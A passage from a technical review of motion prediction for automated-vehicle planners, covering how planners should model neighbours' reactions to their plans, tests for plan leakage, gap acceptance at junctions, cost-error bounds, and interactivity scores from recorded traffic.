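This case is extreme because the noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s², and a driver following the model would almost never choose the robot's plan. If human drivers often chose a plan regardless of the neighbour's behaviour, the weights would be nearly equal and the two predictions would nearly agree. The error is largest for bold plans, which a planner considers to get a neighbour to give way.

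### Why accuracy tests favour the wrong prediction

Recorded traffic contains no interventions, so testing a network on recordings measures how well it has learned observational prediction. Tang and colleagues conclude that if accuracy is the only criterion, a network trained for observational prediction will always beat one trained for interventional prediction.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ways using one network. Giving the network the other vehicle's trajectory only up to the current step raised its main accuracy score by 3.7% over prediction that ignored the other vehicle's future. Giving it the whole trajectory raised the score by 8.2%.

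But Seff and colleagues attribute the better scores largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. In their example, an automated vehicle is stopped behind another car. In recordings, the follower moves off because the leader has moved off. A network given the whole plan can therefore predict from a plan to drive forward that the leader will move too, which makes the plan look safe. If the vehicle carried it out, it would hit the car in front. Seff and colleagues consider some earlier networks open to this mistake, including a Waymo network trained on the other vehicle's entire recorded future, which Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) described in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*.

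Tang and colleagues propose a test that relies on the order of events. A neighbour that sees only what the subject vehicle has done so far can't react in the first second to an action planned for the fifth. Changing the later part of a plan should therefore leave the earlier part of an interventional prediction unchanged.

They split a 6-second plan into three segments of 2 seconds and measured how much each one improves the forecast of the neighbour's first 2 seconds. Their measure is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It averages the improvement from adding a segment over all the combinations of other segments the network might already have. If $\nu(S)$ is the accuracy when the network has the set of segments $S$, the value of the middle segment is

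$$\phi_2=\tfrac13[\nu(2)-\nu(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16[\nu(1,2)-\nu(1)]+\tfrac16[\nu(2,3)-\nu(3)]+\tfrac13[\nu(1,2,3)-\nu(1,3)].$$

To withhold a segment, they replaced it with samples from a separate network that predicts the vehicle's trajectory.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a prediction network that accepts a plan as input, using nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. Trajectron++ receives the plan step by step, but it also feeds a summary of the entire plan into the component that selects among possible futures. They tested the network with and without this summary. The values below are reductions, in metres, in the error of the neighbour's predicted final position.

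| Segment of the plan | Original network | Shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, about 40% of the improvement came from parts of the plan that the neighbour could not yet have seen. The improvement from each later segment was small, around a centimetre, and varied greatly between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear mainly in highly interactive scenes, which make up a small share of traffic. The averages show that later parts of the plan leak into the prediction, but not how dangerous the leak is.

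Removing the shortcut barely changed the distance errors over the full 6 seconds. The average error of the best of six forecasts was 1.61 metres with or without the shortcut, compared with 1.73 metres without the plan. But the gain from using the plan fell from 13.4% to 4.8% on a score based on the probability given to what really happened. A benchmark using this score would rank the network with the shortcut higher. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that benchmarks accept only networks whose values for the later segments fall below a small threshold.

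A network that ignored the plan would also pass this test, so passing is only a minimum requirement. A planner may try plans unlike any in the recordings, and Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for such plans.

*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) turns the same idea into a condition called causal consistency. If two plans are identical up to some stage, the predictions for them must be identical up to that stage too. For example, the vehicle might edge out and then go under one plan, and edge out and then stop under another. If the neighbour is predicted to brake during the edging out under only one plan, the vehicle can appear to gain room from a movement it hasn't made yet.

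### Simulating reactions step by step

Predicting in small steps prevents neighbours from reacting to parts of the plan that the subject vehicle hasn't yet carried out. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) simulate traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, the program moves the subject vehicle along its plan, and a learned driver model chooses every other vehicle's acceleration and steering based on its surroundings. The vehicles can then react to one another's movements in the next step. For an all-way stop where two vehicles are heading for the same exit, the program simulates the traffic once with the subject vehicle going first and once with it yielding. A planner could also revise the plan during the simulation.

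Distelzweig and colleagues use a network that represents motion as a series of tokens, each standing for a short stretch of movement. After each step, their program overwrites the subject vehicle's token with the one from the plan. They describe this as exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because the program replaces the vehicle's movements without reweighting the runs. Tang and colleagues found the same substitution in earlier work that aimed for the observational prediction but fixed the vehicle's movements because the exact calculation was intractable. Intervening is easier to compute, and it also gives the prediction a planner needs.

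The step length also sets how quickly vehicles can react. Seff and colleagues use half-second steps, and within each step the vehicles choose their movements without seeing one another's choices. They justify this by drivers' reaction time, since a driver generally takes at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

The main drawback of predicting in steps is that errors accumulate. Each step starts from the previous prediction, so a small mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in the training data, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared two ways of training their driver model. Behaviour cloning trains the model to copy what drivers did in each recorded situation. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning lets the model drive in simulation and rewards it when a second network can't distinguish its driving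 from recorded driving. They then simulated all the vehicles for 10 seconds.

| After 10 seconds | Behaviour cloning | Training in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that collided | 10.61% | 0.65% |
| Vehicles that left the road | 5.88% | 0.23% |
| Position error | 14.35 m | 13.63 m |

Training in simulation removed most of the collisions but hardly reduced the position error, which is still about three car lengths. The error can stay this large because a simulated driver can drive plausibly without doing what the real driver did.

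Training in simulation can also create a problem, because simulated neighbours may behave less realistically when the subject vehicle's trajectory is fixed. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) compared how three learned traffic simulators behaved when they controlled every vehicle and when the subject vehicle had to follow its recorded trajectory. In one scene, the subject vehicle stops for a yellow light, as the real driver did, and the simulated car behind runs into it. Fixing the subject vehicle's trajectory lowered a realism score by more than 0.05 in 35.6% of scenes for GUMP, 16.7% for TrafficBots V1.5 and 0.6% for SMART.

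Schofield and colleagues attribute this to how the models were trained. GUMP and TrafficBots learned by controlling all the vehicles, so they could avoid a conflict by moving either vehicle, including the one a planner would control in practice. SMART, by contrast, learned from recorded sequences. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with a random 10% of vehicles following their recorded trajectories, its rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%. The driver model of Konstantinidis and colleagues also learned by controlling every vehicle, so it may have the same weakness.

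Distelzweig and colleagues adapted the SMART network, so its low rate is encouraging for their method. But the test used trajectories that real drivers had chosen among those same neighbours, not bold plans that no driver had tried.

### What the recordings leave out

Step-by-step prediction can still be wrong if something missing from the data influenced both drivers. Suppose that in the pulling-out example, neighbours who intend to give way flash their headlights before the forecast begins, instead of easing off after it begins. The recordings contain positions and speeds but no headlights. In the training data, a driver who pulls out has usually seen a flash, so when the planner's vehicle pulls out, the network again assigns a probability of 0.94 to the neighbour giving way. The network passes the test of Tang and colleagues because its prediction used no later part of the plan, but the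 correct probability is still 0.70.

Ortega and colleagues show that this problem affects sequential models in general, and that correcting it requires knowing how the hidden cause influences the rest. Seff and colleagues also accept that observation alone can't, in general, reveal the effect of an intervention. Richer data help, because if the recordings included the headlights, for example, the network could learn to distinguish the two kinds of neighbour.

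Recordings also contain few examples of plans that went badly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested networks that generate a video of the next moments from a camera image and a planned trajectory. For each of 100 scenes that had ended in real crashes, the researchers gave the networks an image from half a second before impact and the trajectory the vehicle had actually followed. Two existing networks, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. Most often, the vehicle in the video left the trajectory it was given, for instance by slowing down, so the video showed the result of a different, safer plan.

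A new network that also trained on accident videos generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It produced false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the accident collection and in at most 1% of clips from nuScenes. The researchers also tested it with a van and a pedestrian dummy, using the generated videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, 30% of the decisions based on Vista's videos were to brake, compared with all of those based on the new network's videos.

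Accident videos show outcomes that ordinary recordings lack, but training on them still gives an observational prediction rather than an interventional one, because the drivers in them were also responding to what they saw. Before the researchers repeated some clips for balance, about 40% of the new network's training clips showed crashes. That is far more than in real traffic, so the share of generated videos with a collision isn't a reliable estimate of crash probability.

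### Broadcasting the plan by radio

Tang and colleagues describe the observational prediction as the reaction of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. The definitions imply that this prediction would not be correct even if a vehicle used V2X to tell its neighbours its plan, although this is an argument and not an experimental result.

If a vehicle broadcasts its plan, a neighbour that receives it can react early to a later part of it, so a correct predictor for informed neighbours could fail Tang and colleagues' test. But ordinary recordings used to train a network contain no informed drivers. The human car in the simulated crossing had no access to the plan either. The observational prediction showed it braking early because the weighting favoured runs in which it happened to slow down.

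In the pulling-out example, half of the neighbours had intended to hold their speed before receiving any broadcast. If a share $q$ of that half would give way after receiving the plan, the overall probability of giving way would be $0.5+0.5q$. The observational figure of 0.94 would be right only if $q$ were 0.88, compared with 0.40 for uninformed drivers. Recordings of uninformed drivers can't show whether the message would raise $q$ by giving the driver more time or lower it by prompting the driver to close the gap first.

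Engineers would need data from neighbours that had received such messages. The vehicle would also have to vary its announced plans for reasons unrelated to the neighbours, for example by choosing at random among several safe moments to pull out. Otherwise it would tend to announce bold plans when its neighbours were already giving way, and the new recordings would have the same bias as the old ones.

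## When neighbours can be predicted independently of the plan

According to Kerner and colleagues, neighbours can be forecast without the plan if their predicted motion does not depend on the subject vehicle's. The non-interactive prediction then equals the interventional prediction for every plan, so the planner can fix the forecast before it starts its search without losing accuracy.

Adding the vehicle's plan as an input can even make the forecast worse in this case, because a network trained on recorded driving may learn to treat a driver's response to a neighbour as a cause of the neighbour's motion.

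Kerner and colleagues describe two applications that meet the condition, a right turn and a left turn from a side road onto a priority road with no traffic lights. For others, they refer readers to a 2022 paper by Kerner and Klenov in *Physical Review E*, from which they also take their forecasting method.

### The gap test

In the right turn, the subject vehicle tries to join the priority road without stopping. Forecasting starts once the car ahead of it on the side road has turned, so that only vehicles on the priority road can still get in its way. At each new measurement, the program works as follows:

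1. It forecasts the motion of the vehicles on a stretch of the priority road around the junction.
2. It calculates the earliest time the subject vehicle can reach the junction, $t_{\min}$, using maximum acceleration or speed. It also calculates $t_{\max}$, when the vehicle would arrive if it slowed safely to a stop there.
3. It looks for two successive vehicles on the priority road, and a merging time $t_E$ between them, that satisfy
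$$t_{\min}\le t_E<t_{\max},\qquad \tau^-\ge\tau_1,\qquad \tau^+\ge\tau_2.$$
Here $\tau^-$ is the time headway of the vehicle behind just after the merge, $\tau^+$ is the subject vehicle's own headway to the vehicle in front, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the minimum values.
4. If it finds such a time, it calculates the acceleration or braking that brings the subject vehicle to the junction at $t_E$, and applies this until the next measurement. If it finds none, the vehicle stops at the junction and waits for a suitable gap.

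As an invented example, suppose every car is 7 metres long and drives at 50 km/h, so it covers its own length in half a second. The minimum headways are 2.0 seconds behind and 0.5 seconds in front, and the subject vehicle can reach the junction between 6 and 11 seconds from now. According to the forecast, the fronts of three cars will pass the junction after 5.2, 7.0 and 11.0 seconds.

The gap between the first two cars is too short. To use the gap between the second and third, the subject vehicle has to arrive at least 1.0 second after the second car (0.5 seconds for that car's length and 0.5 seconds for the headway) and at least 2.5 seconds before the third. Any $t_E$ from 8.0 to 8.5 seconds meets both conditions. If the third car were forecast to pass at 10.4 seconds, no $t_E$ would meet both, and the subject vehicle would stop.

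The three passing times don't depend on $t_E$, because drivers on the priority road have the right of way and, in the traffic model, don't respond to a car on the side road. The test uses the forecast only up to $t_E$, when the subject vehicle starts to influence the car behind it.

This independence is partly a property of the model. A real driver may ease off on seeing a car approach the junction quickly, in case it doesn't stop. Kerner and colleagues could not detect such reactions in their simulations, because the same model both generated and forecast the traffic. They report that the 2022 paper tested errors and delays in the measured positions and speeds, and that the method remained reliable up to a critical size of error. That result doesn't cover drivers who react when the model assumes they won't.

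In a left turn, the subject vehicle crosses the traffic from one side and joins the traffic from the other, so a single $t_E$ must satisfy the headway conditions in both directions. Kerner and colleagues argue that they don't need to simulate this case, because the calculation for each direction is the same. The calculation is the same, but suitable times will be rarer. If each direction is open 30% of the time and the two streams are independent, both are open 9% of the time.

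### After the merge

Once it has merged, the subject vehicle is the leader of the car behind, and that car's motion depends on its plan. The minimum rear headway limits how much the driver behind has to do. Suppose the car behind drives at speed $v$ and its driver wants a headway of $T$. The subject vehicle merges at a speed that is lower by $\Delta v$, then accelerates at a rate $a$ until the speeds match. If the car behind simply held its speed, the gap would shrink by $\Delta v^2/(2a)$. The driver can therefore carry on without braking, and still have the desired headway, if

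$$\tau^-\ \ge\ T+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2av}.$$

With a car behind at 50 km/h, a desired headway of 1.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the right-hand side is 1.94 seconds if the subject vehicle merges at 30 km/h. A minimum headway of 2.0 seconds is then just enough to leave the driver behind undisturbed. If the subject vehicle starts from a standstill, the right-hand side is 4.3 seconds, and with a headway of only 2.0 seconds the driver behind would have to brake to avoid a collision. Whether a given minimum headway allows the car behind to be predicted independently of the plan can therefore depend on the speed at which the subject vehicle merges.

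*Verbundprojekt MEC-View* (Kerner, Kumm and colleagues, 2020), the final report of a German research project on automated driving, describes a simulation of a stronger disturbance. Another car merged from an on-ramp in front of a car with ordinary adaptive cruise control, which sets acceleration from the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The controller aimed for a headway of 1.3 seconds, but the merge left the gap about 17 metres too short, and the car braked at 3 m/s², the most the model allowed. A car with a different controller, which allows a range of gaps, braked much more gently after a similar merge. The effect of a merge on the car behind therefore depends on that car's driver or controller as well as on the headway.

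### How much influence a plan can tolerate

A planner can often use a forecast that isn't strictly independent of its plan. It helps to distinguish three grades of validity:

- Under exact independence, the neighbour moves the same way whatever the subject vehicle does.
- Under small influence, the neighbour's motion changes with the plan, but the planner's estimates of expected cost are still nearly right.
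- Under an unchanged choice, the estimates may be well off, but the plan that looks best is still the best one.

For small influence, a bound on the cost error follows from how far apart the predictions are. Let $P_u$ be the interventional prediction for plan $u$, and $Q$ the non-interactive prediction. A standard measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_y P_u(y)\,\ln\frac{P_u(y)}{Q(y)},$$

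which is zero when the two agree. The natural logarithm gives it in units called nats. Let $J(u,y)$ be the cost of plan $u$ if the neighbour's motion is $y$, and let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost. Then

$$\Big|\sum_y \big(P_u(y)-Q(y)\big)\,J(u,y)\Big|\ \le\ B\cdot\tfrac12\sum_y\big|P_u(y)-Q(y)\big|\ \le\ B\sqrt{D/2}.$$

The left-hand side is the error in the expected cost. Going from $Q$ to $P_u$ shifts probability between motions. The amount shifted is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and each unit shifted changes the expected cost by at most $B$, which gives the first inequality. The second is Pinsker's inequality. If $D$ is 0.02 nats, the expected cost is wrong by at most 10% of the cost's range.

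In the example of the vehicle waiting to pull out across a neighbour's path, the non-interactive prediction puts the probability that the neighbour gives way at 0.52, but the correct probability is 0.70 if the subject vehicle pulls out. The divergence is 0.067 nats, which limits the error in the expected cost of pulling out to 18.3% of the cost's range. The largest possible error is 18%, so the bound is nearly exact.

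The planner also needs to know whether such an error could change its choice. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest cost error for any candidate plan, and suppose plan A looks cheaper than plan B by a margin $m$. Plan A may really cost up to $\varepsilon$ more than predicted, and plan B up to $\varepsilon$ less. Plan A is therefore certain to remain the better one if

$$m>2\varepsilon.$$

If the divergence is at most 0.02 nats for every plan, a margin of more than 20% of the cost range is enough. When the error is bounded separately for each of the two plans, the margin only has to exceed the sum of the two bounds. In the pulling-out example, the correct probability that the neighbour gives way when the subject vehicle waits is 0.50 and the forecast is 0.52, so the error bound for waiting is only 2%. This reduces the required margin from 37% of the cost range to about 20%.

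Prediction errors often don't count against the plan that looks best, although both tests assume they do. If a planner has decided to merge and the driver behind unexpectedly slows down, merging is still the right decision. A reaction of any size leaves the choice correct if it improves the chosen plan and doesn't change the alternatives. The choice goes wrong when a reaction would have improved a plan that the planner rejected.

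Predicting neighbours independently can leave the choice of manoeuvre unchanged and still produce a worse trajectory. In the merge with a shortfall of 1.5 seconds, the non-interactive planner correctly chose to merge, but it accelerated enough to gain 0.75 seconds when the fixed point required only 0.43.

The divergence bound also needs a forecast with some spread. If the forecast is a single trajectory and the neighbour does anything else, $D$ is infinite and the bound is useless. An alternative bound uses the neighbour's distance from its predicted position. If that distance is never more than $\delta$ metres, and each metre changes the cost by at most $L$, then the cost error is at most $L\delta$.

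### Rare collisions

The bound is uninformative when a rare collision dominates the cost. Suppose ordinary driving has a cost between 0 and 10 units, depending on delay and discomfort, and a collision has a cost of 10,000. The range is then 10,000, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 1,000. This is a hundred times the difference between the best and worst ordinary drives, and no realistic margin between two plans could exceed it.

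An important change can also produce only a small divergence. Suppose the forecast probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000, but carrying out the merge raises it to 1 in 1,000. The divergence is only 0.0014 nats, while the expected loss from a collision rises from 1 unit to 10. If merging looked 5 units better than waiting under the forecast, it is actually 4 units worse.

The bound guarantees that the collision probability is within 1 in 1,000 of the forecast only if the divergence is at most 0.000002 nats. Detecting a difference that small would take on the order of half a million comparable encounters.

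A planner can instead apply the bound to ordinary costs and treat collisions separately. If no motion of the neighbour is more than $c$ times as likely under the plan as in the forecast, the collision probability is at most $c$ times the forecast value. In the example above, $c$ would have to be at least 10. Alternatively, the planner can stay clear of every motion the neighbour could physically make, which requires no probabilities but rules out more plans.

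### Conditions on the road

Drivers respond mainly to the vehicle ahead, so the subject vehicle can usually predict its leader's motion without considering its own plan. In ordinary traffic, this is the closest case to exact independence. The vehicle behind is harder to predict because its motion depends on what the subject vehicle does.

Suppose the subject vehicle is driving at 108 km/h, or 30 m/s, with a tailgater 15 metres, or half a second, behind. The tailgater copies any braking one second late. The gap then shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay, so slowing by 6 m/s leaves 9 metres, and slowing by more than 15 m/s ends in a collision. The planner might have to choose between braking for an obstacle and steering around it. It will predict a rear-end collision for almost any lasting slowdown if it assumes the tailgater will hold its speed, and for no amount of braking if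 it leaves the tailgater out.

Low density weakens the influence because the subject vehicle can use existing gaps without anyone's help. At 50 km/h, the minimum headways in the gap-test example require about 3.5 seconds between the fronts of the two cars on the priority road. If cars arrive at random at an average rate $q$, the share of gaps longer than $t$ is $e^{-qt}$. About 75% of gaps are long enough at 300 vehicles an hour, 31% at 1,200 and 17% at 1,800. The formula is too simple for dense traffic, because cars can't follow one another arbitrarily closely, but it shows how quickly usable gaps disappear as traffic increases.

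This condition is hard to meet in a forced merge, where a lane ends beside a steady column of cars with headways of 1.5 seconds. The merging car's plan depends on another driver making room, and a non-interactive prediction leaves out that reaction.

Priority rules help because they settle in advance who adjusts to whom. This works only if the road layout makes the priority clear and drivers obey it. Even considerate drivers can depart from it. Burger mentions drivers who slow down at an intersection to signal that another car can go first, which a forecast based on right of way would miss.

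At a four-way stop, priority generally depends on the order of arrival, not the road layout. A car that brakes later arrives sooner, so its plan can determine whether it goes before or after its neighbour. When two cars arrive almost together, one driver may edge forward to claim the first turn, and the other's response depends on that movement. A planner therefore can't use a rule to fix the order before comparing plans that would change it.

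A vehicle also influences its neighbours less when they are farther away. In the Intelligent Driver Model, the follower's braking term is inversely proportional to the square of the gap when both cars drive at the same speed. At three times the desired gap, the term is one ninth of the maximum acceleration. If the maximum acceleration is 1 m/s², this braking puts the follower about 2 metres behind where it would otherwise be after 6 seconds.

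Two vehicles can be far apart and still depend heavily on each other. Suppose parked cars reduce a street to a single lane for 60 metres. The subject vehicle and an oncoming car each approach at 10 m/s and are 50 metres from their own end of the single-lane stretch, so 160 metres separate them. Each driver will wait if the other is clearly going first, so even at this distance, whether the oncoming car enters depends on the subject vehicle's plan.

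A short prediction horizon gives independence of a different kind. For the half second or more that a driver takes to react, the neighbour's motion can't depend on what the subject vehicle does after the forecast begins. If the neighbour then brakes at a rate $b$ after a reaction time $\rho$, its distance from a constant-speed forecast after $t$ seconds is

$$\delta=\tfrac12\,b\,(t-\rho)^2.$$

If a neighbouring car on a motorway reacts to the plan by braking at 3 m/s² after half a second, it will be 0.4 metres behind where it would otherwise have been after 1 second, 9.4 metres behind after 3 seconds and 45 metres behind after 6 seconds. A planner that looks only 1 second ahead can therefore ignore the reaction, but one planning a 6-second merge would need another reason to ignore it.

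The planner can't simply shorten its horizon either. In the narrow passage, the two cars would meet in the middle after 8 seconds, and the subject vehicle needs 11 seconds to get through. A 6-second forecast contains no conflict because it ends when the cars are each 10 metres inside the passage and still 40 metres apart. With regular replanning, the conflict would first appear after 2 seconds, when the subject vehicle is 30 metres from the entrance and can stop before it by braking at 1.7 m/s². With a 4-second horizon, the conflict would first appear when the vehicle is only 10 metres from the entrance, and stopping in time would require braking at 5 m/s².

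### The frozen robot problem

In Burger's light-traffic merge, the forecast for the single approaching car rules out only a narrow band of positions and times, leaving room for the merging car to enter in front of that car or behind it. In the rush-hour merge, the bands for successive cars leave no usable space between them, so the merging car stops at the end of its lane.

Burger compares this to the frozen robot problem, citing a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. A robot is frozen when the predicted motion of everyone around it leaves no safe path to its goal. At the on-ramp, a driver might open a gap if the car moved towards it, but the planner cannot find this way through because it treats the forecast as fixed.

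If a subject vehicle rejects every gap while moving and then stops, merging becomes harder. With traffic at 50 km/h, it needs a rear headway of 4.3 seconds to merge from a standstill without disturbing the next driver, compared with about 2 seconds in a rolling merge. If 1,200 vehicles pass each hour at random, the share of usable gaps falls from 31% to about 14%.

Under the gap test of Kerner and colleagues, the vehicle also stops when no gap is long enough, but that stop is deliberate. Waiting at the end of a side road is normal, and irregular traffic usually produces a suitable gap eventually. A steady column of vehicles might not produce one, and the end of a motorway ramp is a worse place to wait. In their 2024 paper, Kerner and colleagues use cooperation only when the forecast contains no suitable gap, and a vehicle on the priority road then slows down to create one.

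### Better forecasts and faster replanning

One could object that none of this requires a model of reactions. On this view, vehicles freeze because their forecasts are too uncertain, and frequent replanning corrects for any reaction the forecasts missed. The success of constant-speed forecasts on the nuPlan benchmark partly supports this objection.

Better forecasts do help when a planner rejects a gap because of uncertainty. A forecast usually becomes less certain further ahead, so a cautious planner keeps clear of more road than the neighbour will occupy. Suppose that, in the gap-test example, the third car could pass the junction at any time from 10.2 to 11.4 seconds. A planner that must allow for the earliest time would reject the gap. If a better forecast narrowed the range to between 10.9 and 11.1 seconds, the planner could accept the gap and merge between 8.0 and 8.4 seconds.

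Measurements from the MEC-View project suggest that such improvements are possible. Kerner and colleagues examined how the time gap between successive cars changed over consecutive stretches of road, and found that a gap that had just grown tended to keep growing. The correlation between one change and the next was above 0.5 for gaps longer than 2 seconds and close to 1 for very long ones, while shorter gaps were less predictable. For a 1.3-second gap that had just grown by 0.05 seconds, their model predicted another change of 0.05 seconds, plus or minus 0.075 seconds, with 90% probability.

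This is encouraging because a merging vehicle is most likely to need gaps longer than 2 seconds. But the changes varied more for longer gaps, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error in seconds. The measurements also don't show how a driver would change the gap in response to a particular merge.

Improvements of this kind do not help with the steady column, because even a perfect non-interactive prediction would only increase the planner's confidence that it had to stop.

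The case for replanning depends on the time neighbours take to react. If the vehicle carries out only the first few tenths of a second of each plan, its neighbours have hardly begun to react before it measures their motion again. The forecast may be wrong about what they will do 5 seconds later, but the vehicle will have replaced that part of the plan by then.

Predicting neighbours independently of the plan works if a correct forecast would have led to the same first step, or if a wrong step does little harm and is easy to reverse. Both conditions are common. A car following another at a normal distance can correct its speed continually. When merging in light traffic, a car can start by matching the speed of the motorway traffic, then adjust if the driver behind slows down or speeds up.

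Replanning after each new measurement doesn't work if the first step commits the vehicle. Once two cars have entered a narrow passage, a new measurement will show the mistake, but one of them will have to reverse. Replanning also fails when delay uses up the room for manoeuvre, as on a ramp. Each new forecast shows no gap in the column of cars, so the planner rejects the merge and slows the car a little more. The drivers in the column see a car slowing down and have no reason to make room for it. At the next measurement there is still no gap, as forecast, so the planner has no sign that a different plan might have opened one.

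## How strong the influence is in recorded traffic, and what ignoring it costs

Non-interactive prediction fails when a car must merge from a ramp into a steady column of traffic, but most driving is not like that. Whether a planner can ignore its influence on neighbours depends on how often its plan changes what they do, and on how much worse it drives when it leaves those changes out. Recorded traffic gives some evidence of how often neighbours respond. Measuring the effect on driving requires tests in which the planner actually drives, and in most of these the simulated neighbours react unrealistically or not at all.

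### A score for influence

Tolstaya and colleagues, in their work with the self-driving company Waymo, measured influence by comparing two forecasts of the same neighbour, one made with the other vehicle's future trajectory as an input and one made without it. For each plan $u$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(u)$ between the two forecasts, the same measure that bounds a planner's cost error. Averaging over the plans that the vehicle might carry out, each weighted by its probability, gives

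$$I=\sum_u p(u)\,D(u).$$

This average is the mutual information between the two vehicles' futures, which Tolstaya and colleagues call the interactivity score. It is zero if knowing one vehicle's future gives no information about the other's.

As an invented example, suppose the subject vehicle is equally likely to change lanes in front of a neighbour or to stay in its lane. The neighbour brakes 90% of the time if the vehicle changes lanes and 10% of the time if it stays, so a forecast made without the plan puts the probability of braking at 50%. The divergence for the lane change is

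$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence for staying is the same, so the score is also 0.368.

Now suppose the subject vehicle changes lanes only 10% of the time, while the neighbour responds exactly as before. The probability of braking in the forecast without the plan is then 18%. The divergence is 1.238 for changing lanes and 0.025 for staying, so the score is $0.1\times1.238+0.9\times0.025=0.146$, a fall of 60% even though the neighbour is just as responsive. The divergence for the lane change itself has more than tripled, because the forecast without the plan mostly reflects what happens when the vehicle stays.

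The score is useful for finding interactive scenes in a large dataset, but because it averages the divergence over plans, it can be low for a neighbour that would react strongly to an unusual plan. A planner evaluating such a plan needs the divergence for that plan.

### Nine million pairs of vehicles

Tolstaya and colleagues trained a network on 19 million scenes of urban and suburban driving, totalling 18 years, to forecast 15 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history. The network received the recorded future of one randomly chosen vehicle in 95% of the training examples but not in the other 5%, so it learned to forecast both with and without it. To calculate the score, they used one vehicle's six most likely trajectories as its possible plans.

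They computed the score for 8,919,306 pairs of vehicles and describe interactions as rare in most datasets. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), also at Waymo, similarly report in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that vehicles usually drive straight at a constant speed. To build a dataset rich in interactions, they had to search for merges, lane changes and unprotected turns in a collection orders of magnitude larger than the 574 hours they published.

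Knowing the other vehicle's future reduced the network's weighted error from 3.486 to 3.142 metres, or about 10%. This error is the average distance between the neighbour's real trajectory and six forecasts, weighted by the probability the network assigned to each forecast. The error of the closest forecast fell by only 3%, from 1.207 to 1.170 metres. Usually one of the six forecasts was already roughly correct, and the extra input mainly helped the network choose among them. Some of the gain doesn't come from the neighbour reacting to the other vehicle, because the network was given that vehicle's entire recorded future.

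On Argoverse, a public dataset, Tolstaya and colleagues report a gain of 0.8%, although the two errors they give, 0.7488 and 0.7409, differ by 1.1%. This gain is for the closest forecast, so the fair comparison is with the 3% rather than the 10%. Argoverse forecasts also cover 3 seconds, according to Ettinger and colleagues. The effect of a reaction on a car's position grows with time, so a short test misses most of it.

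The score also helps pick out the few cars that matter. A scene in the Waymo data typically contains 10 to 32 cars. Tolstaya and colleagues deleted all but a few of them and measured how much worse the network then predicted the automated vehicle's own trajectory. Keeping the cars with the highest scores worked better than keeping the nearest when they kept up to four, but worse when they kept more. In one scene, the highest-scoring cars were ahead and behind in the same lane, while the nearest were several lanes away.

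This suggests that planners can use a forecast that takes little computation for most cars. But the test identifies the cars that affect the automated vehicle, and a planner also needs to identify the cars that the automated vehicle affects.

### Influence and its direction

A high score doesn't always mean that one vehicle influences another. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars in parallel lanes slowing down for the same traffic light. Each car's motion is good evidence of the other's, so the score is high, but both drivers are reacting to the light.

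The error can be large. Suppose the light is equally likely to turn red or stay green, and both drivers always obey it. The score is then $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, almost twice as high as in the first lane-change example. Yet the other car would still stop if the subject vehicle ran the red light.

The score also doesn't show who is reacting to whom. Drivers respond mainly to the car ahead, but mutual information is the same in both directions.

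M2I, a prediction method from MIT and Tsinghua University, adds this direction. Zewe (2022), in *Anticipating others' behavior on the road*, describes how it works for a pair of road users:

1. One network decides which of the two will pass first and which will yield. The first is the influencer and the second is the reactor.
2. A second network predicts the influencer's trajectory without considering what the reactor will do.
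3. A third network predicts the reactor's trajectory for each possible trajectory of the influencer.
4. The program calculates the probability of each combination and keeps the six most likely.

In symbols, M2I replaces the joint forecast with

$$P(Y_I,Y_R\mid X)\approx P(Y_I\mid X)\,P(Y_R\mid X,Y_I),$$

where $X$ is the scene and $Y_I$ and $Y_R$ are the futures of the influencer and the reactor. On Waymo's dataset, its forecasts were more accurate than those of the models it was compared with, and they contained the fewest overlapping trajectories.

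A planner could use this split to reserve plan-conditioned prediction for the neighbours that react to the subject vehicle.

The split fails when each vehicle influences the other. Zewe's example is a four-way stop where two vehicles each nudge forward because neither driver is sure who should yield. M2I also poses a problem for planning because it learns its labels from which vehicle went first in the recordings. If it labels the subject vehicle a reactor before the planner has compared its options, that label rules out the plans in which the neighbour yields.

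Later methods extended the idea but kept this limit. *FJMP* (2022) links many vehicles in chains of influencers and reactors, but its graph contains no loops, so no two vehicles can influence each other. In some scenes, a wrong forecast for the influencer also led to a wrong forecast for the reactor. *IMPACT* (2025) uses a simpler division, treating neighbours that yield, overtake or stay nearby as interactive and ignoring the rest. With this filter and further changes, including a similar filter for the map, its main accuracy score rose from 0.460 to 0.476.

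### A high driving score with constant-speed forecasts

Better forecasts are only useful to a planner if they lead to better driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested this on nuPlan in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* and found that a planner could drive well with a very simple forecast.

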